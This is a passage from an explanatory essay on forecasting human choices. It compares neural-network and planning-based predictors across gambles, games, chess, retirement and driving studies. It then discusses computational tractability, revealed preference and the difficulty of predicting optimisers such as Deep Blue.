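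| Gambles, choices13k | Not at all | Unconstrained neural network (84.8% agreement with the majority) | None tested | No comparison; the test used held-out gambles |
| Matrix games | The opponent's reply | Neural network given the payoffs (MSE 0.0073) | Mixture of reasoning levels, with noise varying by game (MSE 0.0096) | The network, on held-out games |
| Retirement | Up to 20 years | Probit (chi-square error 57) | Dynamic programming (24 to 34) | The planner, on a bonus the company had never offered before |
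| Chess | Several moves | Maia-3 (57.1% of moves) | Allie with search (55.9%) | Maia-3, on held-out blitz games |
| Four-in-a-row | Several moves | Neural network (41.7% of moves) | Search model with one set of parameters for everyone (34.9%) | The network, on held-out moves from the same phone app |
| Driving and cooking | The partner's next few actions | Network or clone trained on recorded actions | Model that assumes the partner's goal | The planner, with unfamiliar simulated drivers; the clone, on the next actions of real cooks |
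| Centaur, two-step task | One further choice | Centaur (negative log-likelihood 0.51) | Model combining habit and planning (0.61) | Centaur, on people's next choices under a new cover story |

People had nothing to plan in the first two rows, so only the other six compare the two kinds of predictor. In those, a network predicted choices better than the planner four times, the planner did better once, and the driving and cooking studies gave mixed results.

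### Why the cheap predictors did well

Predictors that leave out planning may do well because people plan little. This fits newcomers to a board game, whose moves a one-step predictor forecast better than a deep search did. It also fits much of the play in matrix games, where a model of players who ignore the opponent's payoffs comes close to the network's accuracy. It doesn't fit the rest, because the four-in-a-row model forecast worse without its search, and D'Eon and colleagues' network, which could not reason about the opponent, predicted less accurately than a formula with two parameters.

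People may instead plan, and their choices may form a pattern that a predictor can learn. Such a predictor should fail when the situation changes, as the retirement probits did with the bonus and the driving network did with the robot's new manoeuvres.

The remaining possibility is that a network has learned to plan internally. The most direct evidence of look-ahead comes from Leela's chess network, which learned from a search engine and not from people. Reichman and colleagues note that the choices13k study used a network with just 32 neurons and two hidden layers, which leaves little room for a hidden search, and a search would be no use for choosing between gambles. Maia-3 and Centaur are much larger. Nobody has tested whether the forecasts of these two models, or of the four-in-a-row network, depend on look-ahead, so the evidence can't yet distinguish hidden planning from a learned pattern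 in these cases.

The cases in the table also differ in both the amount of data and how closely the tests resembled the training data. The networks that beat planners were trained on about 90,000 to 83 million choices, and their tests mostly resembled their training data. The retirement models had the records of 993 workers and were tested on a new incentive. Either difference could explain why the planner predicted better there. Reichman and colleagues expect flexible models to overtake simple ones as data sets grow, because more data reduces the risk of fitting chance variation.

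Researchers could separate the two by training both kinds of predictor on millions of four-in-a-row games, then blocking some squares of the board and scoring the forecasts without retraining. Centaur's transfer tests come closest to this experiment, and their results are mixed. Centaur beat the specialised model on the third slot machine but lost to a specialised model on card sorting.

### A ceiling on the cost of predicting a person

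People make choices with brains that have limited time and space. In *Tractable cognition*, van Rooij (2017) concludes from this that only functions computable with realistic resources can describe how a mind works. This is the Tractable Cognition thesis, and Besold and Robere (2013) also start from it in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*.

Under one definition of "realistic", the P-Cognition thesis, a function is tractable if the time to compute it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Suppose a shopper is choosing which of 50 items to take, and the value of each may depend on the others. A method that needs n² steps for n items would take 2,500 steps, while trying every combination would take 2⁵⁰, about a million billion.

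A more permissive version lets computing time grow explosively with some quantity, provided that this quantity stays small in practice. If only 5 of the 50 items affect one another's value, the shopper can try the 32 combinations of those five and judge the other 45 one by one, for 77 evaluations in total. *Tractability and the computational mind* compares the two versions on categorisation, language and social reasoning, and finds that in several cases the P-Cognition thesis fails and the permissive version holds. In one case of social reasoning, the tasks that people seem to find hard do not match the tasks that need more computation.

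If the thesis is right, a forecaster who knows what a person computes can run the same computation, so predicting the person need not take much more computation than the person uses. The thesis gives no reason to expect prediction to take less. The thesis is also loose, because it concerns how computation grows with the size of the problem, not how many seconds a choice takes. Orr and colleagues make a related complaint about Centaur, that "bounded rationality" means something only if someone specifies the bounds.

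Knowing what a person computes is the difficult part. According to Reichman and colleagues, it is NP-hard to decide whether any classifier below a given size fits a set of choices, so a small rule may exist that nobody can find. Some useful rules are easier to recover, such as one that weighs future payoffs by a constant discount factor, like β in the retirement models. Another is a finite automaton, a machine that switches between a few internal states as events occur, which some theorists use to model people with limited reasoning ability. An algorithm by Dana Angluin recovers the automaton efficiently if it can choose which questions to ask, but a forecaster with only a record of past choices can't do that.

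Simple heuristics can reduce the computation each decision takes, but something then has to find heuristics that work. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examine three proposals of this kind: that people make the best use of limited computation, that they carry a toolbox of heuristics, and that the mind consists of many specialised parts. They argue that each proposal only moves the intractable problem to evolution. Similarly, predictors that use little computation can depend on computation done earlier, as the chess networks that learned from an engine's search did.

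### Hard problems with easy explanations

Economists can study whether a problem's difficulty affects people's choices. In the standard theory, consumers buy whatever they value most among the things they can afford. Finding that best option can be computationally hard in the worst case, which makes the theory look doubtful.

*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states Afriat's 1967 theorem that purchases fit a utility-maximising consumer if and only if they contain no revealed preference cycle with a strict relation in it.

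For example, apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2 on Monday, and the prices swap on Tuesday. On Monday a shopper spends 10 on 2 apples and 4 loaves, although 4 apples and 2 loaves would have cost only 8. On Tuesday the shopper spends 10 on 4 apples and 2 loaves, although Monday's bundle would now have cost only 8. Each purchase implies that the shopper strictly prefers the bundle bought that day to the other, and no increasing utility function can produce this cycle.

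Now suppose that the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves on Monday, and 2 apples and 4 loaves on Tuesday. Each purchase costs 8, and on each day the other bundle would have cost 10. There is no cycle, so some utility function must fit. One that does is

u = the smaller of (apples + 2 × loaves) and (2 × apples + loaves)

On Monday the first quantity equals the money spent, so no affordable bundle can score above 8, and the shopper's purchase scores exactly 8. Tuesday works the same way. Other bundles tie with these purchases, which the theorem allows. Computers can quickly find the best bundle under this function by linear programming.

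Echenique, Golovin and Wierman proved in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2010) that if a data set fits any utility-maximising consumer, it also fits one whose utility a computer can maximise in strongly polynomial time. The number of arithmetic steps then grows at most as a fixed power of the number of quantities in the problem, however large those quantities are. So no one can show from a finite list of purchases alone that the shopper solved a hard problem.

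The theorem covers purchases people have already made and doesn't predict the next one. The two purchases above also fit a shopper who maximises apples × loaves. If apples then cost 1, loaves cost 3 and the shopper has 12 to spend, the earlier function predicts 12 apples and no bread, while apples × loaves predicts 6 apples and 2 loaves. Both functions are easy to maximise, so ease doesn't help a forecaster choose between them, and the real shopper may be using neither.

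### Where limited computation does show

The result doesn't carry over to every kind of choice. Camara, in *Tractable Choice* (2023), considers someone who makes many risky decisions at once, such as an investor choosing among thousands of shares. He assumes that the person maximises expected utility, treats the decisions as interchangeable and has only a realistic amount of time. If NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as most computer scientists believe, the utility function must then be a sum with one term for each decision:

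u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

Someone with this utility makes each decision without looking at the others, a habit called narrow choice bracketing. The formula excludes people who value their total as anything other than a sum. In the two-round game with a target of 6 points, the prize depended on the total in a way the formula excludes. Two rounds are easy to think through, but with hundreds of different gambles no fast method would find the best combination every time.

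If the decisions aren't interchangeable, some of them can affect one another, but only if such links are sparse, like the 5 items among 50. For a chooser who meets Camara's first set of conditions, a predictor that takes decisions one at a time loses no accuracy. This would be a reason, unrelated to the size of the data set, that prediction can work with little compute.

One objection is that people are not Turing machines, the idealised computers for which theorists prove such results. Camara replies that his results only require that people can't efficiently solve problems thought to be fundamentally hard. Another objection is that worst cases may be rare, so someone could solve the 99% of problems that take a minute and settle for a poor answer on the rest. Camara agrees that this is a reasonable way to choose, but notes that it isn't rational in the standard sense, which requires choosing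 the best option every time.

Camara shows that, for many goals, no fast method of choosing can both guarantee a fixed share of the best payoff and look like the maximisation of a utility function. Some fast methods without the second property guarantee at least half of the best payoff. A sensible person with limited time may therefore make choices that no expected utility model can reproduce. This matters to forecasters because real people probably do choose sensibly. A predictor built from separate tendencies, such as BEAST, isn't limited to choices that fit an expected utility model.

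Equilibrium theory is also harder to test than consumer theory. A researcher can test consumer theory quickly by looking for cycles in the data. *Descriptive complexity and revealed preference theory* (Galambos, 2019) shows that checking whether players' observed choices could be Nash equilibria is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose answers are quick to verify. This result concerns testing the theory on past play, and the matrix games in the table were small enough to solve exactly.

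### Predicting a perfect optimiser

Predicting a chooser who never misses the best option is different, because it amounts to finding that option. Suppose a program always plays the best move in chess, and each position has exactly one. Anyone who could predict the program without error could play perfect chess by making the predicted move, and anyone who could play perfect chess could predict the program. Prediction therefore can't take less computation than the quickest way of finding the best move.

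Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site about mathematics and AI, applies the argument to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was not a perfect player, but anyone who could predict its every move would play at least as well.

The argument is narrower than it may look:

- If several moves are equally good, solving the problem is no longer enough. The forecaster also has to know how the program chooses among them.
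- The cost depends on the quickest solution and not on the program's own method. In noughts and crosses, where the best moves are common knowledge, a perfect player is easy to predict. Arbital makes an exception for simple, closed domains of this kind.
- The forecaster has less computation than the program. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true, and it shows that the barrier is the cost of the calculation.
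- The predictor makes no errors at all. One that was right in 99% of positions would still make a mistake in about a third of 40-move games, and the argument doesn't show how much computation it would need.

People make many errors, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. But it does suggest that a forecaster needs to solve more of the chooser's problem as the chooser gets closer to the best choice. The chess results fit this, since engine search clearly improved forecasts for players rated above 3000 but added little for ordinary players in the tests so far.

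A forecaster can also solve the problem better than the chooser does and then model the chooser's mistakes. Regan (2024) predicts chess players' moves from the values that strong engines give them. He points out that a move's value influences its probability, because the player is trying to find good moves, whereas in insurance the cost of an accident doesn't influence its probability. With this approach, predicting a move may take far more calculation than the player did to choose it.

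### Forecasting moves and forecasting results

Whether a predictor is good enough depends on its use. A chess predictor that matches 52% of moves is far better than guessing, but if its successes were independent, it would predict ten consecutive moves correctly 0.14% of the time (0.52¹⁰). At Maia-3's 57.1%, it would do so 0.37% of the time. Getting ten in a row right half the time would require matching 93% of moves, which is impossible because players of the same strength choose different moves too often.

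Correct predictions in chess are probably not independent, since some stretches of a game are full of obvious moves. Suppose that half of all ten-move stretches are easy, with 84% accuracy, and half are hard, with 20%. The average is still 52%, and the chance of predicting all ten moves correctly rises, but only to about 9%, even in this extreme case.

The winner can be much easier to forecast. On the usual rating formula, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

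1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points. A master rated 2500 should score about 99.7% against a novice rated 1500. The forecast needs two ratings and no moves. It also needs the assumption that both players want to win. If the master is letting a child win, the ratings are the same and the forecast is wrong.

In this case, assuming that the agent optimises is itself the simple way to predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance: a forecaster treats something as an agent with beliefs and goals, and works out what such an agent would do. Without the stance, a forecaster would have to trace a chess computer's program or circuits to predict its moves. Orr and colleagues say behavioural economics and decision theory work similarly, predicting behaviour from a person's surroundings and goal. They cite Herbert Simon, who called this explanation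 from the outside.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, finds it remarkable that people can predict a result without predicting any of the steps towards it. A reader objected in the discussion thread *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* that the same is true of coins, which have no goals. Nobody can predict a single fair toss, but a thousand tosses will give between 450 and 550 heads more than 99% of the time.

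Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty contains a thought experiment that separates the two. An imaginary player called RandomBlue picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer would give to Deep Blue's moves in that position. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to do much better. For coins, the probabilities of single tosses determine the probabilities of the total. For Deep Blue, the observer also knows that the moves serve a goal, which the move-by-move probabilities don't capture. The observer should also treat an unexpected move from Deep Blue as probably better than it looks, and one from RandomBlue as probably a blunder.

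The version of Allie without search is close to a real RandomBlue. It predicted single moves almost as well as the version with search, but it performed 364 points below its opponents rated 2500. By the rating formula, those opponents should score about 89% against it.

Forecasting from the chooser's goal works well for predicting results when the chooser has many chances to correct mistakes. A chess master who overlooks something on move 12 can still recover later in the game, and many different games end in a win. In a single gamble or a one-move matrix game, the choice itself is the only thing to forecast, and the chooser cannot correct a mistake later.

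The same assumption can be enough for one purpose and too vague for another. A driver will almost certainly try to avoid a crash, but a robot car has to predict whether the driver will brake, move over or hold their course before it edges out of its lane.
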